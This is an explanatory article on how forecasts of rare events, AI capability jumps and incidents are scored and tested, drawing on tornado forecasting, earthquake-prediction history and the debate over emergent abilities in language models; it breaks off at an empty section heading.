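# Validating and communicating forecasts of AI capability jumps and incidents

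## How a forecast of a rare event is scored

Forecasting AI capability jumps and incidents means estimating how likely an AI system is to suddenly gain an important ability or do serious harm. AI developers, governments and professional forecasters all make such estimates. Both kinds of event are rare, and some of the most feared have never happened, so forecasters have little track record. Seismologists, weather services and intelligence agencies faced the same problem much earlier, and most of the tools for checking forecasts of rare events come from them, especially weather services.

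A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger or earlier than the prior trend implied. If test scores have climbed five points a year and then climb twenty in three months, that looks like a jump, but someone who fits a steeper curve to the same history can call it consistent with the trend. Nobody can score a forecast of a jump unless the forecaster wrote down beforehand the trend line and how large a departure from it would count as a jump.

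An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to causing it, outside a controlled test. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses a narrower definition in *Name it to tame it*. That definition requires actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls events that are only potentially harmful "hazards", so it doesn't count a near miss as an incident. Two forecasters using different definitions can therefore give quite different probabilities of "an AI incident next year" even if they expect the same events.

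Forecasts of either sort can be probabilities or alarms. A probability forecast gives the chance of the event, say 3% within a year, and an alarm is a yes-or-no forecast. Anyone can turn a probability forecast into an alarm by picking a threshold and sounding the alarm whenever the probability passes it. This section covers alarms first because they are easier to check.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled three months of these forecasts into one table:

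| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of the cases, so the 2,680 correct negatives outweigh all the other entries in the table.

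Other fractions from the same table are more useful. The hit rate is the share of events preceded by an alarm (28 of 51, or 55%). The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms not followed by an event (72 of 100, or 72%). The false alarm rate is the share of cases without an event in which Finley raised an alarm (72 of 2,752, or 2.6%).

The last two count the same 72 mistakes, but one divides by the number of alarms and the other by the number of quiet cases, and there were 27 times as many quiet cases as alarms. A developer could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 2.6% for a warning system even though nearly three in four of its alarms were false. Specialists also confuse the two terms. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on modern tornado warnings, defines the false alarm *rate* in its abstract as the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, which is the ratio. A later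 *Corrigendum* (2009) to the paper is titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

Murphy reports that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle called Finley's 96.6% a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". Finley's critics also proposed replacements for percent correct. Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by luck (about two, in Finley's case) and got a score of 0.22 out of a possible 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate and got 0.52. Forecasting "no tornado" every time scores zero on either measure.

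### What an alarm implies, and when to act on it

Suppose an event happens in 1% of comparable cases. This is its base rate, the frequency before considering any special evidence. Suppose also that a warning sign appears before 90% of these events, and in 5% of the cases where no event follows (its false alarm rate). If the sign has just appeared, how likely is the event?

Out of 10,000 cases, 100 contain the event, and the sign appears in 90 of them. The sign also appears in 495 (5%) of the 9,900 cases without the event. It therefore appears in 585 cases, and the event follows in 90 of them, or 15.4%, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives. The sign raises the probability about fifteenfold, from 1%, but the event is still unlikely.

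The probability depends heavily on the base rate and the false alarm rate. If the base rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same sign gives a probability of under 2%. If the base rate stays at 1% and the false alarm rate drops from 5% to 1%, the probability rises to 48%. For a rare event, the false alarm rate usually matters more than the hit rate, but people who propose a precursor (an observable sign said to come before an event) tend to talk about the hits. A precursor is unvalidated until someone has tested it on new cases, and until then the 90% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate are guesses.

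Whether a 15% chance of an event is worth acting on depends on what acting costs. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, written at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, derives the standard rule, called the cost-loss rule. Protective action costs C whether or not the event happens. Doing nothing costs L if the event happens and zero otherwise, so if the event has probability q, the average cost of doing nothing is q × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than q × L, that is, when q is greater than C/L.

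Suppose that holding back an AI system for extra checks costs its developer $2 million, and that the checks would prevent an incident costing $40 million. The threshold for holding back is 2/40, or 5%. At the base rate of 1%, the expected loss is only $0.4 million, so the developer should go ahead. Once the warning sign appears, the expected loss rises to about $6.2 million, so the developer should hold back. Roughly 85 of every 100 such delays will prove unnecessary, but delaying is still cheaper overall, because 100 delays cost $200 million and going ahead all 100 times would cost about $615 million.

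Thresholds for acting on a forecast vary widely between users. Richardson lists real cost-loss ratios that include 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a 10% chance of bad weather should prompt the raisin grower to act but not the road crew. This is a good reason to publish the probability and let users set their own thresholds.

Finley's forecasts, which scored below "no tornado" on percent correct, are also useful under this rule. Compared with never protecting, they would have cut costs nearly in half for someone whose protection costs 5% of the loss it would prevent. In units of one tornado loss, never protecting costs this person 51 over the season, and protecting every time costs 140. Protecting only on Finley's alarms costs 28, which is 5 for the hundred alarms plus 23 for the misses.

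This holds only if the probabilities are accurate, the consequences fit on one numerical scale, and the user cares only about the long-run average. The last assumption is reasonable for a road authority that will face thousands of frosty nights, but much less so for a loss so large that it might leave no long run to average over.

### Scores for probabilities

A single outcome almost never proves a probability forecast wrong. An event given a 3% chance can happen even if the forecast was sound. Checking probabilities therefore requires a set of forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

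The oldest rule in common use is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) applied the score to ten actual rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau and got an average of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Both figures are double what the modern version would give, because Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain".

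Skill measures how much better a forecast scores than a simple reference, such as the base rate or "no change". It is usually calculated as one minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the reference's score. A forecast that scores 0.19 when the reference scores 0.42 therefore has a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 55%. A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, and one that only matches the reference has a skill of zero. A Brier score means little without a reference. For example, someone who always gives a 1% chance to an event that happens 1% of the time will score about 0.01 on average, which looks excellent but takes no knowledge of the particular case.

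The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Scores closer to zero are better. A 10% forecast scores −2.30 if the event happens and −0.11 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average score stays at minus infinity however good their later forecasts are.

Both scores are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Researchers do not always use proper scores. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved that a betting-style score seismologists had used to rank forecasting models is generally improper. In one of their examples, the true chance in each map cell was 0.1%. One model had this right and another put it three times too low. When they scored each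 against a reference model that was five times too high, the wrong model got the better score a third of the time and the right one almost never did.

A good score depends on calibration and resolution. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events a forecaster calls 10% likely should occur. Resolution is the ability to tell cases apart, so that events given high probabilities happen more often than those given low ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary papal election with 100 cardinals to show that a well-calibrated forecast can have poor resolution. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5%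 to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the "10%" cardinals won, but is clearly more useful.

The proper scores correctly rank the second forecaster above the first. Summed over the hundred cardinals, the Brier score is 0.99 for the first forecaster and 0.85 for the second, and the logarithmic score is −5.60 for the first and −3.20 for the second. The Brier score can be split into parts that show where the gain comes from. Both forecasters' scores include 0.99 for the uncertainty of the question. The second forecaster's score also includes a penalty of 0.05 for poor calibration and a reduction of 0.19 for resolution.

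For very rare events, though, the Brier score barely separates a forecast of 0% from one of 0.1%, because it works with absolute differences. Yet the first forecast means "never" and the second may be a serious warning. Serafini and colleagues note that a flat forecast of zero beats, on average, any forecast more than twice the true probability. If an event happens one time in ten, "never" scores 0.100 on average and "25%" scores 0.113, which is worse. *The problem with the Brier score* makes the same criticism and concludes that the score cannot be trusted to choose between two such forecasts.

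Averaging scores across rare and common events further obscures skill at forecasting the rare ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but guesses on the coin flips averages 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips gets a better average, about 0.10. The league table of an AI forecasting tournament can mislead readers in the same way.

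The logarithmic score compares forecasts by the ratio of their probabilities, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends it where decisions depend on unlikely events with large consequences. However, if a judge wrongly rules that an event occurred, a forecaster who honestly gave it a tiny probability receives a very large penalty. Such errors are a real possibility with capability jumps, because people can dispute whether one has occurred.

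### Why rare events resist testing

When events are independent, a forecaster's logarithmic scores add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole record of outcomes, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains. The gap between two forecasters' totals therefore measures how strongly the record favours one over the other. We can use this to work out how long a test has to run.

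Take two forecasters of a yearly event. One says 3% every year, the other says 1%, and the truth is 3%. In a year when the event happens, the first gains ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.099 on the second. In a quiet year the first loses a little: ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204. Events come in 3% of years, so the average gain per year is

0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0330 − 0.0198 = 0.0132.

The evidence favours the 3% forecast by 20 to 1 once the total gain reaches ln 20, which is 3.00. At a gain of 0.0132 per year, that takes about 230 years.

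The 230 years is only an average. About seven events should occur in that time, but there could by chance be four or ten, and in nearly half of such runs the evidence would still fall short of 20 to 1. The record over a period that one person could observe is close to useless. Even if the 3% forecast is right, there is a 40% chance that thirty years will pass without an event, and such a record would favour the wrong forecast of 1% by a little less than 2 to 1. If the truth is 1%, reaching 20 to 1 in its favour takes even longer, around 325 years on average.

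The calculation also assumes that the true chance stays at 3% for more than two centuries, which would be a risky assumption for AI even over two years.

One way to get more observations is to watch many places at once, since 23 places over ten years also make 230 years of observation. Seismologists do this by dividing a map into cells. Serafini and colleagues took 10,000 cells and compared a forecast of 0.1% per cell, which implies ten earthquakes on average, with a forecast one-third as high, which implies about three. Even when the 0.1% forecast was exactly right, the logarithmic score failed to show which forecast was better about 70% of the time, because at least twelve earthquakes are needed for the confidence interval for the score difference to exclude zero.

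Pooling also works only if the cases are independent, and in AI they often are not. Developers use similar methods and buy from the same suppliers, so one flaw may cause problems at several of them in the same month. Forecasting questions can be correlated too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about American politics in 2025, asked before the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who assumes that one candidate will win has about an even chance of scoring very well on dozens of these questions from that single guess.

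### Testing on the past and on the future

Waiting 230 years to test a forecasting method is impractical, so most tests are backtests, which check a forecast rule against events that happened before someone made the rule. A backtest takes little time or money and can rule out bad ideas, but it is weak evidence that an idea is good because the person who made the rule already knew the outcomes.

The effect can be large without any dishonesty. Suppose a researcher looks at five past capability jumps and considers 20 possible precursors, all of them worthless and each present half the time by chance. The chance that a given precursor was present before all five jumps is 1 in 32, but the chance that at least one of the 20 was is 47%. If one was, the researcher publishes it with a record of five out of five.

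Backtests of AI forecasters have further problems. The tester asks a language model to pretend that it is some earlier date and predict what came next, and Paleka and colleagues found several ways the answer can leak. One is that a backtest includes only questions whose outcomes are already known. If a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have reached that age until 2026. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had outcomes that could be deduced this way, and in another at least 10% did. Search engines can also leak answers. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 still ranked the city's virology institute near the top, apparently because the ranking reflects what people came to care about later. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove these leaks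 raised any published scores, but they argue that nobody can rule it out.

A prospective test closes these gaps because the forecaster fixes the rule and publishes it before the outcomes exist. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, and the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group of seismologists, runs its experiments this way. Such tests take time, and a great deal of it when the events are rare. Serafini and colleagues sensibly suggest calculating beforehand whether the test is likely to produce enough data to tell the competing forecasts apart.

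A prospective test must also count the cases in which no event occurs. Public judgement of forecasters usually skips these, because people look for whoever predicted a disaster after it has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecaster with one who deliberately added a large constant to every forecast. Across all the observations, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the exaggerator's was 2.51. When they scored only the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35.

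## Earthquake precursors and the Parkfield prediction

Seismologists have been testing possible earthquake precursors for about sixty years, including small earthquakes, well water, animal behaviour, electrical signals and slow ground movements. They have given up on most of them. Researchers who look for warning signs inside neural networks during training face many of the same difficulties and have a much shorter record to learn from.

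### Haicheng and Tangshan

In 1966, after two strong earthquakes near Xingtai in northern China, premier Zhou Enlai ordered a national monitoring programme to predict earthquakes and warn people. Nine years later the programme seemed to work. Small earthquakes had occurred for months around Haicheng, a city of 90,000 in the north-east, and on 3 February 1975 they became much more frequent. Early the next morning the government began closing factories and urging people to stay outdoors in the cold. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck at 7:36 that evening and destroyed or seriously damaged almost 90% of the city's buildings. The US Geological Survey thought 100,000 casualties would have been normal for such an earthquake. The death toll was 1,328, according to *Earthshaking Events*, an article from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution.

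The details stayed secret for three decades, until Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues reconstructed the decision from declassified documents and interviews. The blog post *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006) describes their work. The team concluded that the prediction was real but rested mainly on foreshocks, the small earthquakes that come before a large one, and less on changes in groundwater, ground movement and animal behaviour. Local officials made many of the decisions themselves, and some places evacuated far more thoroughly than others. The style of the local houses also helped to keep the death toll down.

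On 28 July 1976, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake flattened the city of Tangshan, killing 242,000 people according to the South China Morning Post. The same national programme had issued no official warning. Tangshan had no foreshock sequence like Haicheng's. Some large earthquakes have no foreshocks, and most bursts of small earthquakes aren't followed by a large one. A rule of evacuating whenever small earthquakes became more frequent would therefore have missed Tangshan and emptied many other cities unnecessarily. Haicheng would count as one hit in Finley's table, but nobody had counted the false alarms.

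### Parkfield

Seismologists in the 1970s expected to predict earthquakes routinely within a decade, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*. The most careful American attempt took place at Parkfield, a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) lists earthquakes of about magnitude 6 there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them were roughly 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with an average of 21.9 years.

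The 1934 earthquake came about a decade too early for the pattern, but the 1966 one was back on schedule. Bakun and Lindh explained this with a model in which stress on the fault builds at a constant rate and the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit. In this model, a foreshock might trigger the break early, as they supposed had happened in 1934, but the earthquake could never come late. They therefore left out 1934 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates. The line put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either way, so they expected it before 1993. The government's National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council endorsed the forecast.

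The prediction depended heavily on leaving out 1934. Fitting the same kind of line to all six dates puts the next earthquake in early 1983, two years before the paper appeared, with a 95% range of nearly 17 years either way. Bakun and Lindh admitted in an endnote that the significance of their range was "extremely limited" because they had so few earthquakes. They also gave two less confident estimates in the same note. One analysis of long-term probabilities implied a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993, and the chance was only 31% if Parkfield earthquakes struck at random at their average rate.

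Spring 1993 passed without the earthquake. On the logarithmic score, the 95% forecast gets −3.00, the 67% forecast −1.11 and the random model's 31% forecast −0.37. One outcome can't settle much, but this one favours the random model over the 95% forecast by nearly 14 to 1.

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the deadline. It had a magnitude of 6.0 and broke the expected stretch of fault. Jackson and Kagan's *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (2006) argues against calling the prediction right but late, because it was too vague and an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely by chance. At an average of one earthquake every 21.9 years, the chance of at least one between the prediction's publication in 1985 and September 2004 was about 58%, which supports their argument.

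Scientists in the Parkfield experiment also looked for precursors, because earlier earthquakes there had shown possible ones. In both 1934 and 1966, a magnitude 5.1 foreshock struck 17 minutes before the main earthquake. In 1966, an irrigation pipe across the fault also broke nine hours before the earthquake, and people noticed fresh cracks in the ground twelve days before it. The scientists installed many instruments in the area. Lasers measured distances of several kilometres to within about a millimetre, and strainmeters in boreholes could detect the rock stretching or squeezing by one part in a billion. Other sensors tracked water wells, creep along the fault, and electric and magnetic fields.

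Harris and Arrowsmith (2006) report in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* that none of the instruments at Parkfield recorded anything statistically unusual before the earthquake. According to the California seismic network CISN, there were no foreshocks, and the rupture ran from south-east to north-west, the opposite direction to its predecessors. The strain records suggest that it began in a patch less than 30 metres across. The standard ideas about timing also failed. If an earthquake's size determined the wait until the next one, the fault should have broken long before 2004, and if the wait determined the size, the 2004 earthquake should have been much bigger.

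This is strong evidence because the instruments were running before anyone knew the outcome. It shows that a magnitude 6 earthquake can occur without any precursor that a dense modern network can detect, though it can't show this for much larger earthquakes. It also weakens the case that the broken pipe and the cracks of 1966 were precursors, since people saw their significance only in hindsight.

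### The VAN signals in Greece

While seismologists waited for the predicted Parkfield earthquake, a group in Athens said it was already predicting earthquakes. The group, known as VAN after the initials of Panayiotis Varotsos and two colleagues, measured voltages between electrodes in the ground. From 1981 it reported that distinctive electrical signals appeared before earthquakes. By its own count, it predicted 10 of the 14 Greek earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more between January 1987 and June 1995.

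A proper earthquake prediction must give a time, a place, a magnitude and a level of confidence. *Earthquake forecasting*, an encyclopedia article, adds that it must also state the chance that the earthquake would have happened anyway, and be published in a form that makes failures as visible as successes.

VAN's critics thought it fell well short of this. In *Claims of Success in Using Geoelectrical Precursors to Predict Earthquakes Are Criticized*, a set of letters in *Physics Today* in June 1998, Stavrakakis attributed VAN's successes to chance and wrote that "anyone can predict aftershocks". In the same letters, Robert Geller of Tokyo University and four colleagues traced how the claimed lead time had grown. It was minutes or about seven hours in 1981, 6 to 115 hours in 1984, and one or two months by the 1990s. VAN also counted a prediction as successful if the earthquake was within 100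 kilometres of the predicted place and within 0.7 units of the predicted magnitude, limits it had chosen after the fact.

Such limits are generous in a country as active as Greece, where a magnitude 5 earthquake occurs about every 20 days. VAN had issued 63 predictions in the eight and a half years, some of them naming several possible earthquakes. Geller and his colleagues pointed out that 63 two-month alarms, placed back to back, would cover ten and a half years. They also complained that VAN kept an alarm open after a small earthquake had already fulfilled it, then took credit for a larger one.

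Varotsos and two colleagues replied that independent groups had found VAN's predictions statistically significant, and that the critics were ignoring geography. Each prediction covered a circle 100 kilometres in radius, so in an area of 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres it would take about 30 predictions to get the location of one earthquake right by chance. They argued that cancelling alarms after small earthquakes would penalise even a perfect method of predicting large ones. They also pointed to May and June 1995, when earthquakes of magnitude 6.6 and 6.5 followed messages that outside scientists had already received.

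The two 1995 earthquakes are VAN's best evidence because other people had the messages before the earthquakes happened, but they have to be weighed against all the other alarms. The point about small earthquakes is also fair, but a written rule for when an alarm ends would have removed the problem.

Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, compared the predictions with chance. He took 28 predictions from 1987 to 1989 and 36 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more near the predicted places. Seven of the 36 earthquakes matched a prediction. He then kept the earthquakes' places and magnitudes, shuffled their dates a million times, and counted the matches again. The shuffles produced 3.26 matches on average, and only 3.6% of them produced seven or more.

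VAN's apparent modest success did not survive further checks. The rules had at least six adjustable parts, which VAN settled after seeing the data. A different earthquake catalogue gave six matches, and chance produced at least that many about 10% of the time. Earthquakes also cluster, so anyone who raises alarms during an active period will get some hits. When Kagan removed foreshocks and aftershocks, the probability of doing at least as well by chance was 3.3% under one definition of a cluster and 35% under another.

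Kagan then tried a rule that used no electrical measurements, declaring an alarm nearby for a limited time after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. These alarms also caught seven earthquakes, compared with 2.2 expected by chance. He had tuned the rule slightly to get this result, so it isn't a proven forecasting method either. But because such a simple rule matched VAN's record, that record is not good evidence that the voltages carried any information. Kagan did not rule out a real link between the voltages and earthquakes, but concluded that any link must be weak.

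### The Molchan diagram

A forecaster who declares a permanent alarm for all of Greece will never miss an earthquake there, so any fair measure of alarms has to account for how much time and territory they cover. The Molchan diagram, named after the Russian seismologist George Molchan, plots the share of earthquakes missed on the vertical axis against the share of time and space under alarm on the horizontal axis.

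Suppose that 20 earthquakes occur during a test. A precursor gives each part of the map a changing score, and the forecaster can raise an alarm at a strict threshold or a loose one:

| Policy | Time and space under alarm | Earthquakes missed | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0% | 20 of 20 (100%) | none |
| Strict threshold | 10% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4.0 |
| Loose threshold | 30% | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2.3 |
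| Permanent alarm everywhere | 100% | 0 of 20 (0%) | 1.0 |

Random alarms over 10% of time and space should catch 10% of the earthquakes and miss 90%. Random alarms therefore lie on the diagonal from the top left corner of the diagram to the bottom right, and useful forecasts lie below it. The gain is the share of earthquakes caught divided by the share of time and space under alarm. The strict threshold catches 40% of the earthquakes with 10% of time and space under alarm, a gain of four. If the earthquakes are independent, random alarms would do that well about once in 2,400 tests.

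This calculation can mislead because earthquakes keep returning to the same faults, so an alarm over a tenth of the map may cover far more than a tenth of the expected earthquakes. Suppose the strict alarms covered places and times that normally produce 35% of earthquakes. They would then be expected to catch seven of the 20 by chance, and catching eight would be unremarkable. The horizontal axis should therefore weight each part of the map by its base rate of earthquakes. Kagan's shuffling does this by keeping every earthquake at its original location. By his figures, VAN's alarms covered about 9% of time and space and missed 81% of the earthquakes, a gain of 2.1, compared with 3.2 for his aftershock rule.

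### Testing forecasts before the earthquakes

By the 1990s, many seismologists doubted that earthquakes could be predicted at all, because attempts had repeatedly failed. Much of the field shifted from issuing alarms to estimating probabilities, and began testing forecasts against future earthquakes instead of arguing over whether past predictions had succeeded.

The first big competition of this kind was the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models trial in California. Forecasters divided the state and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each about ten kilometres across. For every cell they stated how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more they expected between January 2006 and December 2010, and the scoring included cells where none occurred.

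Only 31 qualifying earthquakes occurred in the five years, and more than half belonged to a single sequence around a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico, so the trial had much less independent evidence than the number of cells suggests. There was still enough to distinguish between some of the forecasts. The best-performing forecast, by Agnès Helmstetter, Kagan and David Jackson, used the locations of past earthquakes, including very small ones, rather than any exotic precursor. It assumed that large earthquakes tend to happen where small ones do.

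The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability grew out of this trial in 2007 and extended it to other regions, including Japan, New Zealand and Italy. Modellers submit their code to a testing centre, which runs it on an agreed earthquake catalogue and scores the results against rival models. The modellers therefore can't adjust a window after an earthquake or choose a catalogue that makes their results look better, as VAN's critics accused it of doing.

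The models that do well in these tests rely largely on where earthquakes have occurred and how they cluster. During an active spell, the estimated chance of a large earthquake can rise a hundredfold, but the base rate is so low that the chance over the next few days usually stays below a few per cent. Such forecasts offer much less than people had hoped for in the 1970s. An international commission recommended this kind of forecast to Italy after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009.

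### The GPS signal of 2023 and the search since

The search for precursors continued. In 2023 the geophysicists Bletery and Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults begin to slip slowly about two hours before large earthquakes. *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (Bletery and Nocquet, 2024) explains how they got this result and defends it against criticism.

Researchers collected 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they calculated how the ground would move if the fault started to slip at the point where the earthquake later began. They compared this with the actual movement and gave a positive score if the two pointed the same way. They then added up the scores, giving less weight to noisy stations. The total rose during the last two hours before the earthquakes. When they repeated the analysis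 at 100,000 random times, only 0.03% of the results matched the real one on both of their measures.

Within days, the geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard found a problem. GPS stations in the same region share errors, for instance from the satellites' estimated orbits, so they can appear to drift together. When Bradley and Hubbard subtracted this shared noise, the two-hour signal disappeared, as Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* reports. The next day they produced the same "signal" using only noise from stations far from the earthquakes.

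Bletery and Nocquet confirmed both findings but maintained their claim. They added an artificial slip signal to real GPS noise and showed that subtracting the shared noise could erase this signal too. This defence is reasonable but partial, because with most other samples of noise the subtraction made the artificial signal clearer. They also shuffled the expected movements among the stations, which should have destroyed any signal that came from the faults. But 6.5% of the shuffles gave a rise at least as strong as the real one, so the evidence is much weaker than it appeared from the 0.03% figure. Leaving out the three most heavily weighted earthquakes also greatly weakened the signal.

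They have since enlarged the set to 109 earthquakes. One of their two measures became stronger and the other much weaker. They think the tests support a real precursor but do not prove it.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*. They applied the method to the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023 and at first found a striking acceleration in the hours before it. The signal remained after they removed shared noise, and it was strongest at the earthquake's true starting point. It was also stronger than the signals for all 192 imaginary earthquakes placed at other times. But the software had processed each day's data separately and joined the results at midnight, shortly before the earthquake struck at 01:17 UTC. When Wang and colleagues processed the whole period continuously, the acceleration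 vanished. An error in data processing had therefore passed several of the tests that Bletery and Nocquet use to defend their own signal.

Other recent claims have had similar problems. In California, *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor* examined a claim that magnetic pulses increase before earthquakes. The pulses were most common during the hours when people were most active, which suggests that they came from local human-made noise. Journals continue to publish new methods based on machine learning, and Hubbard and Bradley predicted in December 2024 that the latest would not hold up.

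As of 2026, seismologists have no precursor that reliably predicts large earthquakes in prospective tests. Bletery and Nocquet expect future earthquakes to settle whether their signal is real, and they have published their code and data so that others can check. Even if the signal is real, it appears only when data from many earthquakes are added together, and they say present instruments cannot detect it before an individual earthquake.

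## Predicting sudden new abilities while a model is trained

Sudden new abilities should be easier to study than earthquakes, at least in small models, because researchers can train the same model dozens of times and measure what happens inside it during training.

A language model learns by predicting text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Training lowers the loss in many thousands of small steps. Larger models and longer training lower it further, along a regular curve called a scaling law.

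Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, it can barely change when a model gains a new ability. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and predicting one token in 10,000 requires adding three-digit numbers. If the model suddenly masters addition and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to zero, the overall loss drops from 2.0000 to 1.9995, a change that nobody watching the loss curve would notice.

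### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models, and they listed dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation increased by several orders of magnitude, then scored sharply higher at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about five times as much computation.

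Experts could also misread a failure. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested changing it. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, later did better than guessing without that change.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰:

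| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | almost none |
| 90% | 34.9% | almost none |
| 99% | 90.4% | almost none |

The model improves steadily at single steps, but its score for whole answers stays near zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score exactly zero on 100 problems, so it will seem to lack the ability.

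Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps became smooth curves. Even the smallest models beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring when tested on many more problems. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because those methods are also among the most common in BIG-Bench. They demonstrated the point better by creating "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks simply through choosing a harsh enough score.

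Scoring doesn't explain every case, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined performance on two exam-style benchmarks using accuracy and two continuous measures, including the Brier score. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting values. Their results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score. Schaeffer and colleagues had written that they were not claiming large models cannot have emergent abilities.

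Both sides were partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues gave forecasters a useful method. If success at single steps rises smoothly, forecasters can extrapolate it and calculate when whole answers will start to succeed. But small errors grow quickly in this calculation. If an answer takes ten steps, a forecaster who expects 85% success per step predicts that 20% of whole answers will be right, but if the true rate is 95% per step, 60% will be right. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that models gave rising probabilities to the right answers before their scores rose, but this had not enabled them to predict when the scores would rise.

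The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters for safety. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps, a model that completes only nine has not broken in. A sudden rise in successful break-ins would harm victims even if the model's underlying ability had improved smoothly.

### Forecasting a large model from small ones

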